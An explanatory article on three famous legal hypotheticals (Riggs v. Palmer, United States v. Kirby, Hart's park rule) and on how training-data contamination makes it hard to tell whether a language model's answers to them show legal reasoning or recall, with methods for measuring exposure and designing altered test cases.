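# Famous legal hypotheticals in AI training data, and how to build new versions that test reasoning

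## Three famous cases about the letter and the purpose of a rule

Legal hypotheticals are short cases, real or invented, that law teachers use to see how students apply a rule to facts. In many of the best-known ones, the wording of the rule supports one answer and its purpose supports another. These cases also interest people who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model's answer might show whether it applies rules blindly or sensibly. But it might show only that the answer was in its training data. This is a particular concern for three cases that lawyers have cited and argued over for decades: the New York murder case *Riggs v. Palmer*, the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Kirby*, and an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Anyone writing new versions to test reasoning rather than memory first needs to know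 the facts of the originals and how firm the accepted answers are.

### Riggs v. Palmer

In August 1880 Francis Palmer, a farmer in northern New York, made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs Riggs and Mrs Preston, and the rest of his property to his grandson Elmer. According to the New York court opinions in *Riggs v. Palmer*, Elmer lived with his grandfather, knew what the will gave him, and killed his grandfather partly to stop him from changing it. Meyer (2024) reports in *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*, a history of the dispute, that Palmer died in April 1882 after drinking from a bottle of rum that contained strychnine, when Elmer was sixteen. A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder that November, and his two aunts went to court to keep him from taking the farm.

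They lost twice, before a court-appointed referee and then before a panel of three judges. New York's statutes set out how a person could make or revoke a will, and no clause barred a beneficiary who had killed the testator (the person who made the will) from inheriting. In 1889 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the decision five to two.

Judge Robert Earl, who wrote for the majority, began by conceding that the statutes, read literally, "give this property to the murderer". He then contrasted the text of a rule, meaning what its words cover, with its purpose, meaning what the rule is there to achieve. The wills statutes exist so that people can leave their property to those they choose, and so that courts carry out their last wishes. To decide whether a case falls within a statute's purpose, Earl borrowed a test from an old digest of English law. The judge imagines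 asking the lawmaker whether he meant to include the case, and gives the answer that an upright and reasonable man would have given. Earl could not conceive of a lawmaker who meant to give an estate to the person who had murdered for it.

Earl also had a separate argument that does not depend on the purpose of wills statutes. The common law, the body of rules that judges have built up through their decisions, contains the maxim that nobody may acquire property by his own crime. Earl held that such maxims control every statute, whether or not the legislature mentions them. Three years earlier, the US Supreme Court had refused to let a man collect on a life insurance policy after he murdered the person insured. Anyone who rewrites *Riggs* has to keep the two arguments separate. If a new version replaces the wills statute with a rule about fishing licences, for example, the argument from the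 purpose of wills no longer applies, but the maxim may still apply.

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented, and Judge Danforth joined him. Gray admitted that the aunts' position appealed to the conscience, but he thought conscience could not decide the case, because the legislature had listed the ways to revoke a will and ruled out all others, and Francis Palmer had used none of them. Gray also had precedents in which the wrongdoer won. In 1820 a Kentucky court let a will stand although someone had snatched it away before the testator could destroy it, and in 1854 a New York probate judge did the same where a son had refused to give his 89-year-old father the document the father wanted to amend. Gray also argued that the criminal courts had already punished Elmer, and that judges had no power to add the loss of a farm to his sentence. Earl replied that the court was taking nothing Elmer owned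 and was only declining to let him gain by the killing.

So the two sides agreed on what the words meant and who deserved the farm, but disagreed on whether a court may depart from the words.

The ruling against Elmer is firmly settled in New York. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* describes it as a bedrock principle of the state's law, with many hundreds of later citations. Legislatures elsewhere have passed "slayer statutes" that bar killers from inheriting. But Meyer found that for about thirty years most American state courts that faced the question rejected *Riggs*, as did the leading scholars. Its reputation rose only after the judge Benjamin Cardozo praised it in 1921 and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin built on it from 1967 onwards. Meyer suspects that Earl's principles were a cover for the judges' real motive. Elmer had gone to a reformatory instead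 of receiving the usual life sentence, and he was free by 1887, so the judges may have found it intolerable that he should have the farm as well. Meyer offers this as a hypothesis that the surviving records can test only in part. The early hostility to the ruling is documented, however, and it shows that a competent lawyer could side with Gray, even though "Elmer loses" is the canonical answer (the outcome that courts or most commentators attach to a famous case).

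### United States v. Kirby

In *Kirby*, a Kentucky grand jury indicted a man named Farris for murder. Farris was a mail carrier on the steamboat *General Buell*. According to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Kirby*, a set of student notes, Sheriff Kirby of Gallatin County boarded the boat with a posse and arrested him, using no more force than he needed. The mail was travelling from Louisville to Cincinnati, according to Petersen's *United States v. Kirby*, a brief for law students, and it arrived late. Federal prosecutors then charged Kirby and his men under an 1825 act that made it a crime to "knowingly and wilfully obstruct or retard the passage of the mail", or of its carrier.

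Under a literal reading of the statute, Kirby was guilty, because he knew that Farris carried the mail and deliberately stopped him. The Supreme Court still cleared him in April 1869 (lawyers date the case to 1868 because it belongs to the court's December 1868 term). Justice Stephen Field wrote in *United States v. Kirby* that general words in a statute should not lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and that courts should presume that the legislature intended exceptions to avoid such results.

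This is an implied exception, which a court reads into a rule even though the rule's words do not state it. The mail statute had no exception for sheriffs with murder warrants, but Field read one into it on the ground that Congress would have wanted it.

He cited two much older stories in support. A law of Bologna punished "with the utmost severity" anyone who drew blood in the streets, but the accepted ruling was that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit, which was a normal treatment at the time. An English statute from the reign of Edward II made it a felony for a prisoner to break out of prison, but it did not apply to a man who escaped because the prison was on fire, since he should not be hanged for refusing to stay and burn.

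The burning prison is a very clear example of an absurd result, meaning an outcome so unreasonable that no sensible lawmaker could have wanted it. Obeying the statute would have killed the prisoner without serving any of the statute's aims. *Riggs* is a less clear example. A murderer's inheritance is shocking, but a legal system can tolerate it, as Gray was prepared to do and as several state courts later did. Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, warns that wrong, silly, absurd, unjust and merely second-best outcomes are different things, and that American courts do not rescue people from all of them. *Kirby* therefore does not show that purpose always overrides text. In 1985 the Supreme Court strictly enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. In 1978 it applied the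 Endangered Species Act to save the habitat of a three-inch fish, while conceding that the public would lose a great deal as a result.

The Bologna law appears again twenty years later in *Riggs*, but in Earl's version a barber opens a vein in the street, and no patient has fallen down in a fit. The outcome may well be the same, since barbers did let blood, but without an emergency the best reason for doing it in the street is gone. Small changes like this can weaken the case for an exception while the story still sounds like the original.

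The U.S. Supreme Court's answer in *United States v. Kirby* is the most secure of the three, and it would be hard to find a lawyer who thinks the sheriff should have been punished. The report notes no dissent, though one justice was absent, and an online database that reprints the opinion counts 72 later decisions that quote its passage about sensible construction.

But the case has a weakness as a test of whether a reader can look past the words of a rule. Before Field reached implied exceptions, he gave a narrower reason based on the text. The statute applied only to people who act "knowingly and wilfully", which he took to mean people who intend to obstruct the mail. On that reading, it doesn't cover someone whose lawful act unavoidably delays the mail for a while. The arrest was lawful because the charge was murder. A warrant in a civil suit would have changed the answer, since public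 servants at work were exempt from civil arrest. Schauer nevertheless lists *Kirby* among the cases where plain meaning and good sense conflict, which is reasonable on an ordinary reading of "wilfully". Still, a reader can acquit the sheriff just by taking "wilfully" as Field did, so the right verdict alone doesn't show that the reader considered the rule's purpose.

### No vehicles in the park

H.L.A. Hart (1958) invented the park rule as a hypothetical in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He was answering the American legal realists, a loose school of the 1930s whom he thought too impressed by hard cases. The rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. It plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word like "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate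 by means of rules, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds this core. Logic cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, so someone has to decide them, and some idea of what the law ought to be makes one decision better than another.

Schauer says the example "almost certainly" comes from a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether a stolen aeroplane counted as a vehicle under a federal statute. He also calls the example the most famous hypothetical in the common law world, and much of its fame comes from the reply Hart received.

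In Hart's uncertain cases, such as whether roller skates are vehicles, the word itself is unclear, so a judge can decide that skates are not vehicles without making an exception to the rule. In *Riggs* and *Kirby*, the wording is clear but applying it literally gives an intolerable result, as it would for the prison-breaker. Lon Fuller, who taught at Harvard, used Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to raise this second problem. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would do if some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial, and other citizens, who found it ugly, invoked the rule. He asked whether the truck, which is "in perfect working order", falls in the core or the penumbra.

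Fuller argued that nobody can apply a rule, even in easy cases, without some notion of its purpose. He said we know at once that a noisy car is barred from the park because we have considered the rule's purpose without noticing, and the car would defeat it whether the aim is quiet or the safety of people walking there. He also invented a second law, which fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off at three in the morning, sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the other man instead would have been unfaithful to the law.

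Schauer thinks the station illustrates Fuller's point better than the truck does. One can argue that a thing is a vehicle only if it can move, and that a truck fixed to a pedestal is therefore no longer one. If so, text and purpose don't conflict, and the example no longer illustrates Fuller's point. Schauer doesn't find this argument very convincing, since people do speak of "disabled vehicles", but he grants that it is arguable. No similar argument works for the passenger, who was asleep. Here too, readers can reach the same verdict by different reasoning. One may allow the memorial because it is no longer a vehicle, while another may call it a vehicle but read an exception into the rule.

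Later writers added to the list. Pierre Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, describes generations of legal thinkers learning their trade on the example, and discusses an ambulance, a pushchair and a wheelchair. An ambulance is a vehicle on any reading, so anyone who lets one in to reach a dying man relies on an implied exception, much as Field did for the sheriff. A pushchair has wheels and carries a passenger, yet few people would call it a vehicle in this setting. A bicycle is harder than either, because Hart never stated what his rule was for. A rule meant to keep the park quiet would allow bicycles, but one meant to protect people on foot could exclude fast cyclists.

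Real park authorities can settle some of these arguments by defining "vehicle." An ordinance in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, defines it as any means of conveyance, expressly including sleds and pushcarts, with an exception for baby carriages and for bicycles and tricycles without motors. That definition settles the bicycle question. It also makes a sled a vehicle, which hardly anyone would guess from Hart's version. The correct answer in a park case therefore depends on the words supplied with it, and Hart supplied very few.

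Scholars also disagree about the theory behind the example. A reviewer at Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend each other's work, wrote that most theorists seem to side with Hart, but that they had come round to Fuller after reading Schauer. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could use purpose instead of language to draw the line between core and penumbra. Everyone gives the same answer for the ordinary car, but the truck, the bicycle and several of the other cases have no canonical answer, so an examiner can assess only the reader's reasons.

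### What a language model has already read

Developers train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. When the model guesses wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to make the right continuation more likely next time. Developers usually then train the model further to make it useful in conversation. The three cases are decades older than any model's training cut-off, the date after which developers added nothing to its training data. They appear in that data many times, in the opinions, casebooks, law review articles, student notes like those that summarise *Kirby*, and web pages that copy one another. Repetition makes a passage easier for a model to reproduce. The repeated material nearly always includes the outcome and the standard reasons as well as the facts, and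 often the standard objections. A question about Elmer Palmer is therefore like an exam question that has circulated with its answer, a problem that researchers call contamination.

LLMpedia's article on *Riggs v. Palmer* gives some idea of how much a model can retain. LLMpedia is an experimental encyclopedia written by language models, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote this article without being able to look anything up. The article gives the correct court, year and citation, 115 N.Y. 506, which the Historical Society of the New York Courts misprints as 115 NY 56 on its page about the case. Its list of judges includes Earl and Gray but omits Danforth, who joined the dissent. If the same model correctly answers whether a murderous grandson may inherit under his victim's will, that is therefore weak evidence that it has weighed a statute's words against their purpose.

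## What it means for a legal hypothetical to be contaminated

A legal hypothetical is contaminated for a particular model if the model's training data contain the hypothetical, its answer, or discussion of it. Discussion matters more in law than in most fields because people write essays about individual hypotheticals, such as Hart's ban on vehicles in a park, which they rarely do for individual maths test questions. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) reports a January 2024 search of the law journals on Westlaw, a legal database, that found 294 articles mentioning Hart close to mentions of a vehicle and a park. If a model was trained on a good share of these articles, its training data include far more than the rule itself, and different parts of that material can help it in different ways.

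### Five kinds of exposure

The simplest thing a model may have seen is the item's wording. Hart wrote that "a legal rule forbids you to take a vehicle into the public park", which later writers shortened to the better-known "no vehicles in the park". The wording lets a model recognise the question but doesn't supply an answer, because Hart left open whether the rule covers bicycles and roller skates.

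A model's training data may also include the outcome of a hypothetical. Most of the hard park cases have no canonical answer, but a few have acquired one. In 2020 Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the US Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, wrote that a ban on vehicles in the park would literally cover a baby stroller (a pushchair), but that no good judge would read it that way. A model that lets the pushchair in may be reasoning from the rule or repeating Kavanaugh's answer.

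Training data can also include the arguments for an outcome, and for the park rule this is probably the most troublesome kind of exposure. Hart's distinction between core and penumbra and Fuller's reply about purpose have been printed many times, and a model can reproduce them fluently for the truck or the bicycle. Grading a model's reasons instead of its verdict therefore doesn't avoid contamination.

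Published variations also include Schlag's ambulance and wheelchair, and scholars who study word use in large collections of text have written about bicycles, aeroplanes and scooters. A test writer who replaces Fuller's truck with a drone may believe the case is new, but a drone has been on a published list of park objects since 2020. Researchers keep adding more variations. Engel and McAdams wrote five rules about vehicles and six purposes for the park rule, then put the model's responses on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a later model's developers could collect them. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the output of one language model often ends up in the training data of the next.

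The last kind is published survey answers from ordinary people. For the park rule, these come from Kevin Tobia, a law professor who asked Americans in 2020 whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. His results include figures for objects that lawyers have never agreed on. About 67% of respondents called a bicycle a vehicle, 51% a wheelchair and 45% a canoe. A model that had learned those figures could seem to understand ordinary English very well.

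### The vehicle survey as an answer key

Engel and McAdams tested whether a language model could give judges cheap evidence of what ordinary people take a word in a statute to mean, using the human answers in Tobia's survey as a benchmark. They chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo over the more accurate GPT-4 because they wanted to see how opinion divides, and they worried that GPT-4 would always return the single most popular answer. They asked about each object 100 times with the model's temperature setting at 1, so that the answers would vary in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned them.

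The first three ways of asking failed. When asked Tobia's question directly ("Is the following a vehicle?"), GPT-3.5 said yes every time for eleven objects and no every time for three, so its answers were far more uniform than people's. It also classed drones, toy cars and wheelchairs as vehicles with high confidence, which Tobia's respondents did not. Asking the model to define "vehicle" first made its answers even more categorical. The third prompt stated that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes. The replies were scattered from 0 to 100, and for almost every object they averaged near the middle.

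The fourth prompt kept the description of the survey but replaced the percentage with seven phrases, running from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". The averages came reasonably close to Tobia's. Engel and McAdams compared the two sets of results with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A small p-value means that a gap that large would be unlikely if both sets came from the same source. The first three prompts gave p-values of 0.0054, 0.0018 and 0.0019. The fourth gave 0.2798, so the test no longer found a statistically significant difference. As they note, this doesn't prove the distributions are the same.

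The match is weaker than it sounds because the test compares the overall spread of the 25 averages, ignoring which object each average belongs to. Swapping the model's scores for the truck and the crutches would not change the result. GPT-3.5's figure for the drone was about 76%, compared with 19% in the survey. Engel and McAdams also chose the prompt for its fit to these 25 objects, and they had no second survey to test it on.

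Each of the 25 percentages in Tobia's benchmark corresponds to a whole number of people out of 73 (the truck's 97.26% is 71 out of 73, for example). This suggests that only about 73 people answered this version of the question, and that 2,835 is the total for all his experiments. With a sample that small, a figure near 50% could easily be off by eleven points in either direction.

The survey could have been in GPT-3.5's training data, because Tobia's article came out in December 2020 and OpenAI gives September 2021 as the training cut-off for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Engel and McAdams list the data's sources as a filtered crawl of the web, a second web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. That list doesn't show whether the survey was included, because a general web crawl can pick up law reviews and the list comes from a July 2020 paper about GPT-3, an earlier model. Engel and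 McAdams treat the size of the training data as the main reason to trust the model, and they count it as an advantage that nobody trained it specifically on legal text. None of their five lessons for future users is to check whether the benchmark was already in a model's training data.

Waldon and colleagues, including Tobia, object to using chatbots as evidence of ordinary meaning because the training data are a poor record of how ordinary people talk. After the first round of training, developers add specially written examples of requests and replies, ratings of which replies are better, and text that other models produced. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can find out what those additions contain. The objection is about the quality of the data, but the additions can also cause contamination. An early and influential project converted 62 existing datasets, many of them built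 to train and test other systems, into requests and replies, so a test question can reach a model a second time with its answer attached.

GPT-3.5 seems unlikely to have been reproducing Tobia's survey, although it may have picked up a general sense of the debate. The third prompt described the survey in detail, including the exact number of participants, and asked for percentages. It was therefore the prompt most likely to elicit memorized figures, but the model's answers were far from the survey's results. The 76% for drones is also evidence against recall.

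That reassurance doesn't carry over to newer models. Kruse later had GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, play the parts of Tobia's 2,835 participants, with realistic demographic profiles, and got a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one (p = 0.915). Kruse discusses contamination as one of the concerns about the method. It is a serious concern with GPT-4o because, according to OpenAI, the model's training data ends in October 2023, nearly three years after Tobia published. We would expect a very close match both from a good simulation of the public and from a model that had learned the results. A simple first check would be to ask GPT-4o what share of Tobia's respondents called a canoe a vehicle.

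### How researchers measure exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data, but this is possible for only a few models. Waldon and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model: closed models, such as those behind the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chatbots; models whose developers release the trained network; and "open data" models, whose developers also publish the training text. They name two non-profit groups, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, as the main developers of open data models. Anyone can search the training text of these models for Hart's sentence or Tobia's figures.

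A search of this kind finds wording more reliably than ideas. A search for "truck" and "pedestal" will miss an article that makes Fuller's argument with a war memorial on wheels and a fussy park-keeper. The search also has to cover data from the later rounds of training, which includes the converted test questions. A result for one model is only weak evidence about another, even though developers draw on much of the same public web.

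Researchers can test a closed model only through its outputs. One way is to give it the first part of a passage and ask it to continue word for word, with the temperature set to 0 so that it returns its most probable answer. The passage has to be hard to guess. Almost any English speaker could finish "no vehicles in the", so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has seen the text. Hart's list of doubtful cases is a better test because neither logic nor grammar requires its order, which is bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and then aeroplanes. A model that gives the cases in that order has very probably seen the passage or a quotation of it.

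A model's failure to continue the passage is less informative than success. Developers train many models not to reproduce copyrighted text at length, so a model may have memorized the passage and still not reproduce it. It may also have learned the substance, including that Elmer Palmer loses, without retaining the exact words, and so fail the completion test.

In 2023, Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu proposed the Data Contamination Quiz, partly to get around such refusals. They take a passage from a dataset and have a language model write three versions that replace some words but keep the meaning. They then give the model under test all four versions in a multiple-choice question, with "none of these" as a fifth option, and ask it to pick the original. The model answers with only a letter, so a filter against reproducing text won't block the answer. Golchin and Surdeanu reason that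 the four versions differ only in wording, so a model that consistently picks the original must have been trained on it.

Some of the right answers will be luck, and the quiz corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model picks the original, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is the model's margin over chance divided by the largest margin possible. Suppose a model picks the original in 70% of the questions and chance would give it 10%. Then kappa is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.60 / 0.90, which is about 0.67.

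Language models tend to pick certain positions in a list more often than others, whatever those positions contain. The chance of picking the original by luck may therefore not be 20%, even with five options. Golchin and Surdeanu first give the model quizzes without the original to see how often it picks each position. If it picks the second option only one time in ten on those quizzes, and the testers then put the original second, 10% is the fairer figure for chance. Using 20% in the same example would lower kappa to about 0.63.

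We can read kappa as an estimate of how much of a dataset the model has seen, but only on the strong assumption that the model recognises the passages it has seen and guesses on the rest. If it recognises a share c of the passages, it will get p_o = c + (1 − c)p_e of the questions right, and solving for c gives the formula for kappa. In the example, the model would recognise about 67 passages out of 100 and guess correctly on about three of the other 33. If the model has some other way of finding the original, c is no longer the share it has seen.

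A capable model might also pick out the original without having read Hart, by noticing that a copy reads slightly oddly. Hart's "toy automobiles" sounds like a law professor in 1958, while "miniature cars" sounds like somebody avoiding the word "automobiles". A careful test-taker could also find the original by comparing the options. Each copy changes a few words of the original, and different copies will often change different words, so the original tends to resemble each copy more closely than the copies resemble one another.

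In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found a similar flaw in related tests, which try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. They examined eight published collections used to judge such tests. Simple programs that never used the model did better than the leading methods, because the texts inside and outside the training data differed in obvious ways. Their paper isn't about the quiz, but it suggests a remedy that also applies there, which is to measure how well one can do with no memory of the text.

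This means running the quiz on passages the model can't have seen, such as hypotheticals that a lawyer has just written and kept offline, with copies made in the same way. The score on those passages becomes p_e. If the model picks the original in 40% of the unseen questions, the 70% in the example gives a kappa of 0.50. If it picks the original in 60%, kappa falls to 0.25, and most of the apparent memory was skill at spotting the original. Without this control, a rising kappa across generations of models could mean only that newer models are better at spotting originals they haven't seen before.

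The quiz doesn't fit legal hypotheticals well, because Kappa describes performance over many questions and the park rule is a single sentence. A tester could cut the articles by Hart and Fuller into dozens of passages, but that would measure memory of the articles. The quiz is better suited to legal datasets with hundreds of items, such as the tax problems in SARA. Even there, it detects only exposure to the wording, so it would find no contamination in a model that had never seen a question but had read ten summaries of its answer.

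### Famous cases and obscure ones

When nobody can inspect the training data, a case's fame is a rough guide to how much a model has been exposed to it. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about random samples of cases from the three levels of the US federal courts. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a case exists, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion, to harder ones about what the court held and how the case relates to others. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on cases that were more prominent, newer or from more prominent jurisdictions.

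The percentages are out of date, since developers have replaced all four models several times. The explanation for the pattern doesn't depend on the particular models. Lawyers write more about prominent cases, so a model has more to learn from. But the size of the difference in current models needs to be measured again. The GPT-5-mini article on *Riggs* shows what a small recent model can retain about a famous case, but not how well the same model would do on an obscure county court ruling.

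Dahl and colleagues also found that the models often answered questions built on a false legal premise without correcting it, which makes it harder to test what a model has learned. If a tester asks why Judge Danforth voted to disinherit Elmer, when he voted the other way, the model may invent a reason even if its training data contained the true vote. Neutral questions are safer, as is the citation-only test described later with the renamed cases.

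*Riggs* and *Kirby* are useful cases to build on because lawyers have argued over them for so long that the strong and weak answers are well known. A forgotten case from the same period would be less contaminated, but the examiner might have only one judge's opinion as a guide to the right answer, and nobody would have pointed out a defect like the double meaning of "wilfully" in *Kirby*.

### Having seen an item and relying on it

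All these methods measure whether a model was exposed to the material, not whether it relied on it. A model relies on the material if it would have answered differently without it in the training data. Every law graduate has been exposed to *Riggs*, but we can't tell from that alone which of them can reason about wills.

So a kappa of 1 on a set of hypotheticals would not show that a model answered them from memory. Even with a kappa of 0, the model might remember the usual answer without the usual words, rather than reason its way to it. A perfect search of the training data would not settle which it did. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with every trace of the case removed, and compare the answers. That would be extremely expensive for a large model, and it is doubtful that anyone could find every trace of a case as widely discussed as *Riggs*.

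Researchers can change the case more easily than the model. If the answer stays the same when a decisive fact has changed, the model was probably not using that fact. Engel and McAdams came close to such a test with the park rule when they told GPT-3.5 why the park banned vehicles, trying noise and fumes, collisions, lost space, damaged lawns, crowding by outsiders, and ugliness. The ratings moved a little, with fewer objects counting as vehicles when the complaint was noise and fumes and more when it was space, but the type of object mattered far more than the purpose. This may not mean the model ignores purpose, because they had asked it to estimate how members of the public would apply the rule, and the public might well care more about whether a thing is a car than about why the council banned it. To test how the model itself handles purpose, they would have had to ask for its own decision.

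Changing a case also brings back the problem of published variations. One obvious way to test reliance on *Kirby* is to replace the murder warrant with a warrant in a civil suit, so that the sheriff should lose. Field dealt with civil warrants in the opinion itself, so a model that gets the altered case right may have reached the answer by reasoning or by reproducing Field's discussion.

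## Recalling an answer and reasoning to it

A right answer on *Riggs* may come from memory or from reasoning, and so may a wrong answer on an altered version. Suppose a test writer changes *Riggs* so that the grandfather dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. The grandson has committed no crime, so Earl's maxim doesn't apply to him, and Gray would have given him the farm even in the original case. If a model still disinherits him, it has made a mistake, but the answer alone doesn't show why.

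### Four explanations of an answer

One possibility is verbatim recall, or answering from a stored copy of the item or its published answer. The best sign of it is that a model answers correctly but fails when the question is reworded without changing any facts. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this idea to models that had solved maths problems without writing out any steps. A model that remembers the answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail on a paraphrase. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and still get the paraphrase right. With *Riggs*, a paraphrase is informative mainly when the model fails, because the case exists in so many wordings that a model that passes may have seen a similar one.

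Template matching is looser. The model matches a story to a familiar type, such as the murderous heir, and gives the usual answer without checking whether the facts still support it. A wrong answer suggests template matching when the story is newly written, with different names and no famous wording, and the writer has removed the fact that justified the usual result. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports something similar outside law. Nine models answered questions that were written like riddles but contained no trick, so the literal answer was correct. They looked for an inventive answer in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. The trick-free questions were probably not in the training data, so the models had no stored answer to retrieve, and the riddle format was enough to trigger the search for an inventive one. The lower rate on these questions suggests that their content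 also had some effect.

Models make the same kind of mistake on famous puzzles, although verbatim recall is harder to rule out there. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed the constraints or numbers in 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. Eleven models did almost perfectly on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that every model did worse on 97 famous puzzles rewritten to be trivially easy than on the hard originals. Two models then moved 64 of the easy versions to a new setting, keeping the logic and the answer the same. If a model fails the easy version but solves it in the new setting, it can evidently do the reasoning and failed because the easy version resembled the famous puzzle.

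Interference occurs when a model applies a familiar rule instead of the different rule stated in the question. For example, a prompt might supply a statute that lets a killer inherit under his victim's will unless the will says otherwise. If the model disinherits him anyway, it may be applying the familiar rule that killers can't inherit from their victims. To check, the tester can put a rule of the same form into an area with no famous competing rule, such as harbour moorings. If the model applies the rule correctly there and goes wrong only with wills, interference is the most likely explanation. The evidence for interference comes mainly from altered statutes, which are discussed later.

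The remaining explanation is rule-application competence, meaning that the model's answers change with legally relevant features but not with irrelevant ones. Success on matched sets of unseen cases is evidence for it. A competent model rules that the poisoner can't inherit the farm, that the blameless grandson can, and that replacing the farm with a fishing boat makes no difference. One such set isn't enough, because a model guessing at random would get all three cases right one time in eight.

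Recall, template matching and reasoning are explanations of particular answers, so one model may recall *Riggs*, match a template on a variant of it, and competently apply an unfamiliar rule in the next question. To separate these explanations properly, a test must vary both the facts and how familiar the case is, and include every combination of the two.

### The argument from contamination

The case against using famous hypotheticals is that the model has seen the answer and can therefore give it without reasoning, so a right answer is no evidence of reasoning.

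The opening premise is safe for Elmer's defeat but shakier for Hart's bicycle, which has no canonical answer for a model to have seen.

There is some recent legal evidence that a model can answer without reasoning. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, the facts of 110 US Supreme Court cases and the central yes-or-no question in each. The models sided with the Court in 90.88% of cases on average, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 57.27%. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to recall, though they had no comparison with cases decided after the models' training cut-offs. The summaries of the facts came from Oyez, a website about the Court, and their writers may have known the results and hinted at them. Still, at least one justice dissented in every case, so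 it seems unlikely that a model would side with the majority nine times in ten by reasoning alone from a short summary.

A right answer is stronger evidence of reasoning when a model that reasons is much more likely to give it than one that doesn't. Suppose a new question has two possible answers, and a competent model is right 95% of the time while an incompetent one guesses and is right 50% of the time. A right answer is then 1.9 times as likely from the competent model (0.95 / 0.50). Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be competent or incompetent should now put the probability that it is competent at about 66%. If the question is instead *Riggs*, and the incompetent model remembers the outcome 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and the estimate rises only from 50% to 51%.

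So contamination can remove nearly all the value of a right answer as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model hadn't reasoned. If it did, the estimate in the example would fall towards zero instead of staying at about 50%.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested how well models answer when they can't rely on recall. The researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and 50% on a private set of university-entrance questions. Since nobody had published the private questions, most of the loss probably comes from the new format, which forces a model to eliminate every other option, rather than from contamination.

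The size of the drop varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini, then a new reasoning model, fell only from 89% to 65%. o3-mini had very likely been trained on many of those questions, and it could still answer most of them once the remembered option was gone. This doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from recall, because a model that remembers the old answer could notice that it is missing. But the model would still have to draw an inference from that, not just repeat what it had stored.

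### Memorising and reasoning in the same model

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided uncertainty about what a model had read by supplying the material themselves. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that both of them are knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because a knight would never call himself a knave. So his statement is false, and Ann must be a knight. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then he is the knight and Ann is the knave. A computer program can generate any number of these puzzles, make small changes like this one, and work out the new answers.

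Xie and colleagues trained two models further on these puzzles: Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini. For most puzzle sizes they used 1,000 examples. They then measured memorisation with this score:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. The score is Acc × (1 − CR). If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and gets 40 of those 90 right after the change, its score is 0.90 × (1 − 40/90), or 0.50. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it can't solve the puzzles, since a model that solves none also scores zero.

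On the eight-person training puzzles the score was about 0.5. Unreliable reasoning without any memory would also produce a score above zero, but if a model solves each puzzle independently with probability p, and the changed version is equally hard, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score of 0.5 therefore points to something beyond unreliable reasoning. The models also did much worse when the change affected the logic than when it affected only the wording. When the puzzle redefined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the score for Llama3-8B reached about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept treating knights as truthful, which would be a case of interference.

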